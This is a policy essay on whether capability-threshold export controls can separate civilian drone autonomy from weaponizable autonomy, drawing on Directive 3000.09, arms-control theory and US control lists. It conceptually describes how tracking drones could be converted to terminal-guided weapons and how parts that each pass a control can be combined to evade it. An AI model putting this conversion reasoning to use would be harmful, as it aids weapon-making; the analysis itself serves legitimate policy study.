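# Can Capability-Level Controls Separate Civilian Autonomy from Weaponizable Autonomy?

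## What autonomy consists of and what a capability-level control is

In robotics, autonomy is a machine's capacity to carry out a task without a person directing each step. Drones with some autonomy already spray crops, photograph quarries and power lines for mapping firms, and carry parcels beyond a pilot's sight. Armed forces want much the same functions for finding and striking targets. Governments that want the civilian trade to grow and the military trade to stay in trusted hands have relied mainly on export controls, which list items that a seller may not ship abroad without a licence. Most of these items are described by technical parameters.

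Many entries on those lists are capability-level controls, meaning restrictions that apply because of what an item can do, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. One example is a rule that requires a licence for any drone able to stay in the air longer than a set time, whether the buyer surveys forests or bombs towns. Such rules are attractive because an inspector can measure flight time but not intentions. But civilian products keep improving. *Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a primer by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) based on interviews from late 2021 and early 2022, found export thresholds "struggling to keep pace" with civilian drones. It suggested that better batteries alone might push some civilian models into the dual-use category, which covers items with both civilian and military uses. Whether a threshold could work better for autonomy than for flight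 time depends on what autonomy consists of.

### The autonomy stack

Engineers break autonomy into a chain of functions called a stack. The boundaries between functions are partly a convention, since real software often merges two or three of them into a single neural network, but the chain is a fair guide to what an autonomous system has to do.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
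| Perception | Camera images, sometimes thermal, radar or laser-ranging data | Objects and surfaces, each with a place in the scene |
| Navigation | Satellite signals, motion-sensor readings, images of the ground | An estimate of position and speed, and a route |
| Target discrimination | The detected objects, plus a description or learned model of what to look for | Objects sorted into those to pursue and those to ignore |
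| Guidance | The chosen object's position relative to the drone | Steering commands to the motors |
| Decision to act | Everything above, plus a rule or an operator's order | An action: film, release a load, strike, break off |

A hobbyist's camera drone can follow a cyclist and film from a few metres behind after its owner taps the cyclist's image on a phone screen. A drone carrying an explosive charge can steer itself onto a vehicle that its operator has marked in the video feed, even if the radio link drops during the last stretch of the flight. Automatic steering over this last stretch is known as terminal guidance.

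Perception is nearly the same in civilian and weaponizable autonomy. A neural network receives camera frames, draws a box around each object and labels it. UNIDIR lists object detection, classification and tracking among the things AI does for drones in general, without a separate military version. The difference lies in the training data, and it may not be small in practice. One network has learned from pictures of people and bicycles, the other from pictures of vehicles seen from above, some of them half hidden. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowledge about people working with robots that transfers from civilian to military use without substantial change from knowledge that does not. Searching a field for weeds or a disaster site for survivors resembles military surveillance, so what is known about it transfers. The paper's example of knowledge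 that does not transfer is a surgical robot moved from a civilian hospital to a military one, where bandwidth is limited and the signal is intermittent. Likewise, a detector that performs well on a sunny cycle path may do badly in smoke, although its function is the same.

A drone can navigate with or without satellite signals. With them, a receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Without them, the drone relies on an inertial measurement unit, a package of motion sensors whose readings the software adds up to estimate the drone's position. Errors in the readings add up too. An accelerometer that reads too high by a constant *b* puts the position wrong by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds, so with *b* at 0.01 metres per second squared the estimate is 18 metres out after one minute and 1,800 metres out after ten. Cameras can correct this drift by following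 features on the ground or matching them to a map. UNIDIR rated flight without satellite signals as a much higher priority for militaries, which expect jamming, than for civilian users, though some civilian users need it to inspect tunnels or the undersides of bridges. To stay behind a cyclist or reach a vehicle already in view, the drones in the example need their position relative to that object, not their position on Earth.

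Target discrimination is harder for a camera drone than it seems. If the cyclist it is following passes behind a tree and two others come out from the far side, the software must find the right one again. An armed drone has the same problem when it follows one vehicle in a line of vehicles, and up to this point only the data differ. Users who mean to employ the armed drone lawfully also need it to tell military trucks from civilian ones and friendly forces from hostile ones, which a drone filming a cyclist doesn't have to do. This extra ability does not define a weapon, though, because a careless user can do without it and accept a worse weapon that sometimes hits the wrong truck.

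Guidance turns the gap between where the object is and where it should be into steering commands. The camera drone holds a set distance, while the armed one closes the distance to zero. For a slow drone and a parked truck, switching from one to the other is little more than a change of setting, though civilian drones often have collision avoidance that works against it. A fast drone chasing a swerving vehicle has less time to correct mistakes, so the switch also takes engineering work.

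The decision to act is computationally the simplest link, a rule or a button press. The armed drone and the camera drone differ in what that decision triggers. UNIDIR divides a drone into the vehicle, the remote-control system and the payload, which is anything the vehicle carries that it does not need in order to fly, such as a sensor, medical supplies or a weapon. The armed drone carries a charge and a fuze, which detonates the charge at the right moment, while the camera drone has no equivalent of either. But even a drone with no lethal payload can serve as a weapon if someone crashes it into a target, as UNIDIR points out.

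The choice of what to attack is the other thing that exists only in the weapon. In UNIDIR's list of drone functions, target acquisition and strike are solely military, while relaying communications, logistics, surveillance, and search and rescue are shared with civilian use. Target acquisition is an odd fit for the solely military group, because technically it is the same detecting and tracking that a rescue drone does, and its purpose is what makes it military.

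### What makes a weapon autonomous

When software does not perform one of these functions, a person does. A typical strike by an FPV drone, a small craft flown through a live camera view, involves three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. Software takes over these jobs one at a time, in no fixed order.

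International forums have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). Hepworth and colleagues say the most commonly cited definition comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ..." Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A weapon that can do this without an operator still counts as autonomous even if an operator is able to override it.

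Bondar and Mande rightly describe this definition as functional rather than physical, since size, speed and materials play no part in it. But it covers only weapon systems, and the directive excludes unarmed platforms, whether or not they are autonomous. The camera drone therefore falls outside the definition because it has no weapon, however well it can pick out and follow a moving object. The definition was meant to distinguish some weapons from others, not weapons from cameras. If a rule-maker used it for that second purpose, the word "weapon" would make the distinction before autonomy was considered.

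The directive has a second category, the semi-autonomous weapon system, which "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself in, provided the operator keeps the choice of target. The example drone is semi-autonomous, even with terminal guidance, when its operator has marked one particular vehicle. If the same operator sends the same drone down a road with orders to hit any truck of a certain model, it is an autonomous weapon system, because a particular formation of vehicles counts as a specific target group and a model of vehicle does not. The airframe, camera, network and steering software could be identical in both cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026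 article in an online journal of security law, also distinguishes the categories by who judges the target, and complains that people routinely confuse them.

Whether a homing missile counts as semi-autonomous can depend on how it is used. The directive classes a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous if it relies on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on. If the same missile were fired carelessly into a crowded area, its seeker would be selecting the target.

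Most writers treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and Hepworth and colleagues describe it as a spectrum. A machine can be autonomous in navigation but not in target selection, or the reverse, like a fixed gun that fires at anything that moves. It can act alone for two seconds or two hours, over one field or a whole district. UNIDIR uses "autonomy" for navigation and object identification and explicitly excludes the use of a lethal payload, while the directive covers selecting and engaging targets, so a drone can be highly autonomous in one sense and barely autonomous in the other. Adding the word "fully" does not clarify much. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, with Russia's V2U coming closest, but some pages later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Hepworth and colleagues find no accepted benchmark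 for a fully autonomous weapon, and they consider the criteria China used when it backed a ban in 2018 technologically and logically implausible. A ban on those terms would presumably have covered few or no real weapons.

The definition may also change. The 2023 text replaced one from 2012, and on June 5, 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In late July Just Security still described the update as pending. Bondar and Mande want it to cover the software that assigns targets across many drones at once, because they say the decision to strike is increasingly made there. Senator Ruben Gallego, in a letter to the defense secretary (Gallego (2026)), worried that a rapid rewrite could cut testing short or weaken commanders' judgement over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI,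 Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee has put the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defence bill. Of these proposals, Bondar and Mande's is the most awkward for controls that measure physical items, because a weapon could then be partly a program on a server, which has no airframe to measure.

### Capability, design intent and end use

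A rule can control a technology based on its capability, the intent behind its design, or its end use and end user. A capability rule depends on what the technology can do. A design rule depends on what its makers developed it for. In export law this is the "specially designed" test, which considers whether someone developed an item for a controlled purpose or gave it properties peculiar to one. An end-use rule depends on who is buying the item and why. Officials call it a catch-all because it can cover items that appear on no list.

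A capability rule against "drones that can lock onto and follow a moving object" treats the two drones alike. A design rule clearly separates them when they leave the factory, but it becomes unreliable once somebody adds a conversion kit, the hardware or software that gives a civilian drone a weapon function, to the camera drone. An end-use rule separates them in principle even after modification, but it depends on the buyer telling the truth and on the goods staying with the buyer.

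Directive 3000.09 mixes these approaches. It defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do. Intended use also determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and approval at the same level again before fielding. An operator-supervised system does not need that approval if it defends a staffed base against a saturation attack, as an air-defence gun does, and engages only equipment, not people. The same interceptor would need approval if it were sent out to hunt for targets. The Pentagon can rely on intent because it orders, tests and uses the weapon itself, whereas an export officer looking at a crate of drones does not have that knowledge of their intended use.

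"Capability" has two senses. The older one is an item's measured performance, such as its flight time, payload or sensor resolution. The newer one is what an AI model can do when given a task, and AI developers use this sense when they set thresholds for their most capable models. Performance is fairly stable, and a technician can measure it on a bench. A model's ability can be observed only through tests, which show what the testers managed to draw out, and new training can change it quickly. The Pentagon requires that weapons allow for such change, and testers must confirm that a system's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". It also requires a new senior review when a previously approved weapon's algorithms or intended target sets change substantially, so a new set of targets can require a review even if the hardware is unchanged. Both senses apply to the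 detector in the cyclist's drone, because it is an AI model inside an item with a specification sheet.

### Three tests for a clean boundary

Suppose a rule controls everything at or above a threshold *T* on some capability *x*. Three conditions must hold for this threshold to separate weapons from civilian goods.

1. **Weapons need the capability.** No weapon worth worrying about works with *x* below *T*. Otherwise the people the rule is aimed at stay under the line and lose little.
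2. **Civilians do not.** Few legitimate products have *x* at or above *T*. Otherwise the rule lands on farmers and film crews, and officials must either license them in bulk or raise the line.
3. **Crossing the line is costly.** Lifting an item from below *T* to above it takes money, skill or time that the unwanted user lacks. Otherwise the goods pass inspection and become weapons afterwards.

All three tests are matters of degree, and a control that does poorly on one may still be worth having if it slows someone down. The ability to follow a moving object fails the second test because civilian drones use it too, for example to follow a cyclist. It does poorly on the first because pilots can steer a drone into a target by hand. The explosive charge and the fuze do far better, but they aren't part of the autonomy stack. Hardly any civilian drones need them, and most weapons do, though a drone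 that simply crashes into its target does not.

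## Theory: when a technical threshold can separate two uses

A specification sheet can distinguish weapons from civilian goods only if they differ in a listed specification. Arms control negotiators faced this problem long before camera drones, because a treaty that bans a weapon usually still allows related civilian technology, and each side must work out which of the two the other is building. The political science study *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sets out to explain why telling them apart is easy for some technologies and almost impossible for others.

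### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe's theory has two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. They judge it by the technology's physical properties, how far military and civilian development overlap, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert the civilian version. Battleships are highly distinguishable because they carry heavy guns and armour and shipyards build them differently from cargo ships. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper.

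Low distinguishability creates a detection problem because outsiders need close inspections to detect cheating. High integration creates a disclosure problem because those inspections reveal too much. An inspector checking that a commercial drone factory isn't building armed drones will also learn how its power systems work and how many military drones it could produce in a war. A technology with both problems falls in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where verifying a deal requires inspections that states won't accept.

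They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. They split a technology into periods if its character changed over time, which gave 29 cases. They followed a codebook, but used judgement to weigh the evidence and give each variable a final score of high or low.

| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
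| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases: long-range rockets after 1970, satellites before 1970. States reached agreements with little trouble over monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States reached many agreements, with restricted inspections or none. |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases. Nuclear, chemical and early biological technology produced agreements, through inspections or a narrow ban on use. Early rockets, early rifles and hypersonic vehicles did not. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones after 2006, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology after 1970. The one agreement, on biological weapons, has serious verification problems. |

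The best evidence comes from technologies whose civilian and military versions became easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. Space rockets then grew larger and stayed on open pads, while the military put its missiles into hardened silos. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two programmes apart, and in the arms talks of that decade the United States stopped demanding inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change to the rockets rather than to better spy satellites. If they are right, a technical threshold works best where the two uses favour different designs.

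Civilian and military uses were harder to separate in space technology. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. The two uses differed at the end of the approach, as they do between a drone that films a truck and one that hits it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans, who regarded it as civilian, struggled to find a way to prove it. The talks were stalling in 1979, the same year the two governments signed a treaty on ballistic missiles, which makes it harder to blame the failure on bad relations alone.

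The scores still warrant some caution because Vaynman and Volpe assigned them as well as building the theory. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, so scoring even one differently would matter. They also deliberately leave out other causes of failure, so the theory explains what technology contributes to an outcome but does not predict the outcome by itself.

Vaynman and Volpe rate drones as highly distinguishable from 1982 to 2006, when almost only armed forces and intelligence services flew them. They lower the rating from 2006, when the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial drone licence. Civilian and military models came to look alike and do similar work, and converting one into the other took few changes. In 2006, US agencies adapted a Predator, a drone known for firing missiles, for domestic surveillance and disaster relief by removing its weapons and advanced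 sensors. Export limits from the earlier period covered a shrinking share of drones on sale. The low rating applies to drones as a whole, but Vaynman and Volpe note that some expensive drones remained almost exclusively military. A high enough threshold might still separate those from civilian drones.

They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because any sign of military purpose would be hidden in a system's code, and because states will build AI into so much else that they won't let rivals examine it. They propose regulating behaviour instead of capability, but concede that states could then respond only after the damage is done.

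Their subject is mainly treaties between states. Customs officers have an easier job in one respect, because they inspect goods at home and no foreign inspector learns any secrets. The disclosure problem returns when the exporting government wants to check what a foreign buyer has done with the goods.

### The conversion rate

The speed of conversion is only one of four features in that theory, but it may matter most for software. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applied distinguishability to foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Hickey, then at OpenAI, proposed measuring the spillover from civilian progress with a conversion rate of *y*/*x*, where an *x* percent gain in civilian capability brings a *y* percent gain in military capability. A rate near one means that civilian and military progress are hard to tell apart. Hickey judged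 the rate to be low at the time, because armed forces had barely integrated foundation models and the models weren't reliable enough for many military settings. Hickey also pointed out that drones use different models from office assistants, since a drone has to react quickly using only the computer it can carry.

A rate for drone autonomy therefore has to start from the drone's own software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike succeeds only if the tracker keeps track of the target and the rest of the weapon, from the motors to the fuze, also works. An update written for filming cyclists raises the tracker's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9, a gain of 12.5 percent. If the tracker does equally well on vehicles and the rest of the weapon works half the time, the share of successful strikes rises from 40 to 45 percent. That is also a gain of 12.5 percent, so the rate is one, and it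 would be one however unreliable the rest of the weapon was, because the two chances multiply.

The rate drops when the civilian skill transfers badly. If smoke and half-hidden vehicles confuse the tracker, the same update might take it only from 0.50 to 0.52, a military gain of 4 percent and a rate of about 0.3. Some civilian gains don't improve a weapon at all. For example, a motor that lasts 500 flights instead of 250 greatly helps a crop-spraying business but doesn't help a drone that flies once.

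So there is no single conversion rate for autonomy. The rate is also a flawed guide to thresholds because it measures changes in capability, not the level reached. Once civilian cameras show enough detail to pick out a truck, sharper ones add little to a strike, and the rate falls towards zero. The low rate would then mean that civilian cameras had been good enough for a weapon for years.

### A threshold with invented numbers

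A simple model with made-up numbers combines capability levels and conversion. Each year, civilians place 100,000 orders for drones and people who want to make weapons place 1,000. The government refuses every order for a drone at or above a capability threshold. Some weapon makers can manage with a drone below the threshold. The others must either buy one below it and pay to upgrade it, or give up. The most that each of these others would pay for the upgrade is spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. One in ten of them will pay for an upgrade that costs $9,000, and nine in ten will pay for one that costs $1,000.

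If *m* is the share of weapon makers who can work below the line and *K* is the conversion cost in dollars, the line stops 1,000 × (1 − *m*) × *K*/10,000 weapon orders a year.

| Case | Cost of conversion | Civilian orders refused | Weapon makers who manage below the line | Weapon makers who convert | Weapon orders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good separation | $9,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 95 | 855 |
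| Overlapping needs | $9,000 | 40,000 | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Cheap conversion | $1,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 855 | 95 |

Even a threshold that separates the two uses well blocks more than two civilians for each weapon maker it stops, because there are so many more civilians. A licensing office could let most of those civilians through, but it would have to read their applications.

Where civilian and weapon makers' needs overlap, moving the threshold only exchanges one error for another. If it is high enough to refuse 10,000 civilian orders, it stops 135 weapon makers, while perhaps 850 can work below it. If it is low enough to stop 810, it might refuse 80,000 civilian orders. This tradeoff comes from the goods themselves, so more careful drafting won't remove it.

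In the cheap-conversion case, the threshold is the same as in the good case, so an official who compared only the products on sale would think the rule excellent. The ability to follow a moving object already suffers from overlap, as the three tests showed, and a cheap conversion kit would add a second problem.

The $9,000 represents the cost of the cheapest way around the threshold, which might be a workshop, a false declaration to the licensing office or a purchase from a country that doesn't control the item. Officials call the ease of buying from such a country foreign availability, and it limits how much any control can cost a determined buyer.

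The calculation is different again for software, because most of the expense comes before the first copy. Suppose an add-on that makes a camera drone steer itself into vehicles costs $90,000 to write and almost nothing to install. A group that builds ten drones pays $9,000 per drone, while an army that builds 10,000 pays $9. The same threshold could stop the group without affecting the army, but it would stop neither if somebody published the add-on.

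### Parts that each pass the test

Many controls apply to parts rather than finished drones, which creates a composition problem: a buyer can assemble a weapon from parts that each pass. Suppose a rule controls any motion-sensor unit that keeps its position error under 5 metres after a minute without satellite signals. The unit described earlier, which is 18 metres out after a minute, would not be controlled, and neither would an ordinary camera or a program that matches pictures to a map. If a drone combined all three, the camera could correct its estimated position to within 2 metres every ten seconds and reset its estimated speed as well. Between corrections, the sensors would add an error of only ½ × 0.01 × 10² = 0.5 metres. The drone would stay within about 2.5 metres of its estimated position for as long as the camera could see the ground, well inside the rule's 5-metre threshold.

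The rule limits each part but not what the parts do together. Regulators could control every part instead, but the parts are usually where civilian and military uses are hardest to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe leave components and guidance packages out of their 29 cases because neither is a weapon by itself, so they don't score most of the autonomy stack separately. They quickly coded a few excluded technologies and rated semiconductors, satellite positioning and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They warn against counting these results as support for the theory, since states have little reason to want treaties on computer chips.

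After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had instructions to separate machines for general use from machines meant for making arms, but many machines could do both. One firm produced artillery under cover of railway work, according to the historian Richard Shuster. The inspectors had to keep returning for surprise visits, which they could do only because Germany had lost the war.

Composition can also help the regulator. A weapon needs all of its essential parts, so controlling one is enough if that part is scarce and hard to replace. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works roughly like this. It leaves reactors and fuel plants open to civilian use and relies on inspectors to verify that states do not turn the material to bombs. Hickey rates distinguishability as high for hardware, medium for software, and low or very low for data and algorithms, and so prefers limits on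 weapon platforms to limits on models. That works for Hickey's example, a naval missile-defence system, but less well for a small drone whose airframe anybody can buy. The drone's charge and fuze are better candidates for control. Vaynman and Volpe class conventional explosives as distinguishable, although excavation firms also use shaped charges.

### Falling costs and the value of delay

The cost of conversion rarely stays the same after officials set a threshold. Suppose that in the good-separation case it halves each year. The threshold stops 855 weapon orders in the first year, then about 428, 214 and 107. The unchanged threshold still blocks 2,000 civilian orders every year, so the number of civilian orders refused for each weapon order stopped rises from about two to about nineteen.

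*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models this kind of decay for dangerous AI capabilities. In the model, each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has shown that the capability is possible, copying it usually gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve and more people learn the methods. More actors then find it worth acquiring. A control regime will tolerate only some of them having it, so it must keep out a growing number of others, and the enforcement this requires may eventually exceed what the regime can sustain.

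Sytsma finds that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Sytsma's advice concerns the costs of acquisition and enforcement. Export controls and rules on access to cloud computing raise the cost of acquisition, which most affects actors who find the capability barely worth the money. These measures gain a limited amount of time. Enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises can extend it.

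A much cruder sketch than Sytsma's model shows why the two measures behave so differently. Ten actors want a capability, and the regime tolerates them. The number who want it doubles every year as the price halves. Watching each additional actor costs $1 million a year, and the budget is $50 million. After three years, 80 actors want the capability, and the regime fails because watching the additional 70 costs $70 million. A control that doubles the price delays this by one year, and one that quadruples it delays it by two. If the cost of watching grew only with the square root of the number of additional actors, the same budget would last until the eighth year. It is unclear whether any real agency could watch them that cheaply.

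Defenders of capability-level controls can accept nearly all of this. For them, a control is enough if it makes the military use slower or more expensive for long enough to matter, even if it can't separate the two uses permanently. Suppose a drone costs $500 and converting it costs another $1,000. A buyer with $1.5 million then gets 1,000 armed drones instead of 3,000, even if the conversion cost makes few buyers give up. This argument is good for hardware, where each drone needs its own kit. It is weak for software because copies cost almost nothing, which is why the army paid $9.

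The case for delay also depends on how people use the time. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that an AI capability that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner therefore doubts that restrictions can keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, but treats the interval as an "adaptation buffer" in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Sytsma wants to use the interval for safeguards further downstream, especially on the inputs that turn an AI capability into a harm, because those may stay scarce after the models have spread. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner's 2026 CSIS study of semiconductor controls, concludes that the controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead, and recommends combining targeted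 restrictions with sustained domestic investment.

Delaying access is less useful if the delay falls on the wrong people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the decision whether to publish an AI system's weights (the numbers that training produces), with different actors acquiring a restricted system at different rates. The model leaves out shocks that would reach everyone at once, as a leak might. Even after open release, a lack of computing power or expertise can hold some actors back. The question of whom a restriction delays also applies to drones. In the cheap-conversion case, 855 weapon makers evade the threshold, while the 2,000 surveyors and film crews who obey it lose the restricted capability.

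## Control-list evidence: what the rules for drones measure

Governments write thresholds into law through control lists. An exporter finds the entry that describes a product and checks whether a sale to a particular country needs permission. Countries copy much of the wording from agreements among exporting states, and the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) marks each copied entry with a letter for the agreement it came from. Two agreements matter most for drones. Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime try to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

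Most countries keep separate lists for military and dual-use goods. In the United States, the State Department runs the Munitions List. Apart from firearms, this list is meant for articles that provide "a critical military or intelligence advantage", according to the department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). The Commerce Department runs the Commerce Control List for dual-use goods. Its main drone entry is 9A012. The 9 stands for aerospace, the A for physical goods rather than software, and the 012 for a place among the entries that come from Wassenaar. Entries whose last three digits are in the 100s, such as 9A120 for spraying drones, come from the missile regime. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for each reason.

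### Flight time, range and spray tanks

Entry 9A012 covers non-military drones designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's "natural vision", which means sight unaided except by glasses or contact lenses. Many drones with a live camera fit that description, so endurance largely determined which ones were controlled. The January 2026 text, published in the Federal Register, covered any such drone with an endurance of one hour or more, and those with an endurance of 30 minutes to an hour if they could take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots). Endurance had to be calculated for a standard atmosphere at sea level with no wind.

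Those numbers applied until August 13, 2026, when a new rule deleted the gust criterion and changed the threshold for national security controls to three hours' endurance. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* explains that drones below that threshold now fall under 9A012.a.1 and those with three hours or more under 9A012.a.2. Global Sanctions' *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (2026) adds that the shorter-endurance group is subject only to anti-terrorism controls, which affect few destinations. The table shows the national security requirement for each group, before any licence exceptions.

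| Maximum endurance | Before January 20, 2026 | From January 20 | From August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | Outside the entry | Outside the entry | None |
| 30 minutes to under 1 hour, stable in strong gusts | Licence for all but three countries | No licence for most Wassenaar members | None |
| 1 hour to under 3 hours | Licence for all but three countries | Licence for all but three countries | None |
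| 3 hours or more | Licence for all but three countries | Licence for all but three countries | Licence for all but three countries |

The three countries are Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The old criteria came from Wassenaar's dual-use list, so Wassenaar members that have kept them will treat a drone that can fly for two hours more strictly than the United States now does.

The gust criterion was the only one in 9A012.a that depended much on flight-control software as well as on the airframe and battery. A drone needs spare thrust and a good controller to hold steady in strong wind. Both armies and firms that inspect bridges or wind turbines would value that steadiness. According to DLA Piper (2026), the criterion had captured many widely available commercial drones.

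The missile regime sets three more thresholds. Non-military drones with a maximum range of at least 300 km need a licence on missile-technology grounds whatever their payload. Those that can carry at least 500 kg over that distance get the strictest treatment. Entry 9A120 covers drones with an aerosol dispenser that holds more than 20 litres. The 500 kg figure comes from the estimated weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and the 20-litre figure from fears that someone would spray chemical or biological agents. These thresholds are sensible for those dangers, but they were never meant to identify a drone that can find a truck by itself.

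The endurance and range thresholds overlap but don't cover exactly the same drones. A drone that cruises at 100 km/h reaches both at once, flying 300 km in three hours. At 120 km/h, a drone with an endurance of two and three quarter hours can fly 330 km, so it needs a missile-technology licence even though it is under the endurance threshold. The same endurance also gives a one-way weapon more reach than a civilian drone that has to return. At 60 km/h, a weapon with slightly less than three hours' endurance can hit a target nearly 180 km away, while a survey drone with the same battery can work at most 90 km out.

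Under 9A120, a sprayer qualifies if it has autonomous flight control and navigation, or if a person can control it beyond direct sight. Because either feature is enough, this criterion excludes only sprayers that a pilot must keep in view. An earlier version of 9A012 had a similar criterion, which governments replaced with one based on endurance.

### Why the United States raised the line

The August rule was the second change in seven months. Both changes carried out a June 2025 executive order that told the Commerce Department to speed up exports of American civil drones to foreign partners. In the January rule, the department argued that consumers could now buy, at much lower prices, capabilities that had once given armed forces an advantage. It also found "broad foreign availability" of commercial drones with an endurance of less than an hour.

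It made drones in the 30-to-60-minute group exportable without a licence to most Wassenaar members. It also made certain long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers eligible for Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception that lets an exporter ship to a group of close partners if it meets notification and reporting conditions. Before that, selling these drones to any country but the same three typically required an individual licence. Drones that can deliver 500 kg over 300 km remained ineligible for the exception.

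The Commerce Department estimated that the January rule would save 30 licence applications a year, or about 15 hours of paperwork at its figure of 29.4 minutes per application. The small number could mean that the old control did little to hinder exports, or that American firms had stopped trying to sell such drones to countries where they would need a licence. The estimate is consistent with both explanations, and it doesn't include the cost of waiting for a decision.

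In August the department applied the argument to more capable drones. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute, the department reasoned that widespread foreign supply had undermined controls based on endurance and gust tolerance. Baker McKenzie reports that it also found several long-standing parameters no longer matched the market. This is a good argument against the old line, because a licence requirement loses American sellers business and denies the buyer little. But it concerns what is on sale rather than what a weapon needs, and a drone that flies for two hours was no less useful to an army after August 13 than before.

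The department improved on the second test but did worse on the first, because the new threshold controls fewer civilian products and leaves more potential weapons uncontrolled. It may still be useful. Most battery-powered multirotor drones cannot fly for close to three hours, whereas drones for long-range reconnaissance or long-range one-way attack often can, so a three-hour threshold may identify those long-range types better than the one-hour threshold did. The Chinese government has also adopted a three-hour threshold, according to *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026).

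For drones with less than three hours of endurance, the United States relies more on end-use controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that wrote the rule, kept its restrictions on military end uses and military end users for these drones. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Department Streamlines Drone Export Controls* (2026) notes that the rule also strengthened controls in a few areas, and CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) mentions tighter treatment of certain countries, especially those under sanctions or embargoes. An exporter of a two-hour drone therefore has more reason to find out who the buyer is than to calculate the drone's endurance.

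### Entries that name autonomy or targeting

Autonomy appears more often on the military side. eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, the government's continuously updated text, had two autonomy entries for aircraft as of July 2026, both in Category VIII. One covers "threat-adaptive autonomous flight control systems", which adjust an aircraft's controls or path without pilot input to reduce the risk from hostile threats. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* modified the paragraph to clarify the term. The definition covers a drone that swerves away from an interceptor but not one that swerves around a crane. The manoeuvre may be identical, and if the software avoids anything that approaches fast, the code may be too. The definition distinguishes the two drones only by whether the object they avoid is hostile.

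The other entry covers flight control and vehicle management systems with swarming capability. It applies to drones that interact with each other without human input to avoid collisions, fly in formation and adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment", or, if they are armed, to coordinate their targeting. A drone light show probably falls outside it if each drone only follows a preplanned route. Survey drones are a harder case, because a team that flies in formation, avoids collisions and divides up the remaining work when one drone drops out is arguably adapting to a change in the operational environment. The entry has no "specially designed" condition and no exemption for civilian use, so a farm-mapping company's software could in theory count as a munition.

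At sea, Category VI covers control systems for unmanned vessels whose on-board perception and decision-making let them avoid fixed and moving hazards and obey the rules of the road without human intervention. Any crewless ferry or cargo ship would need that ability to sail safely. The paragraph has no military condition, which makes it the purest capability-level control on autonomy in the list, and it doesn't seem to separate civilian ships from warships. The State Department takes the opposite approach on land. Its 2025 revisions confirm that the method of control is irrelevant in classifying a ground vehicle, so officials judge a self-driving truck by its armour and weapons, as they would any other truck.

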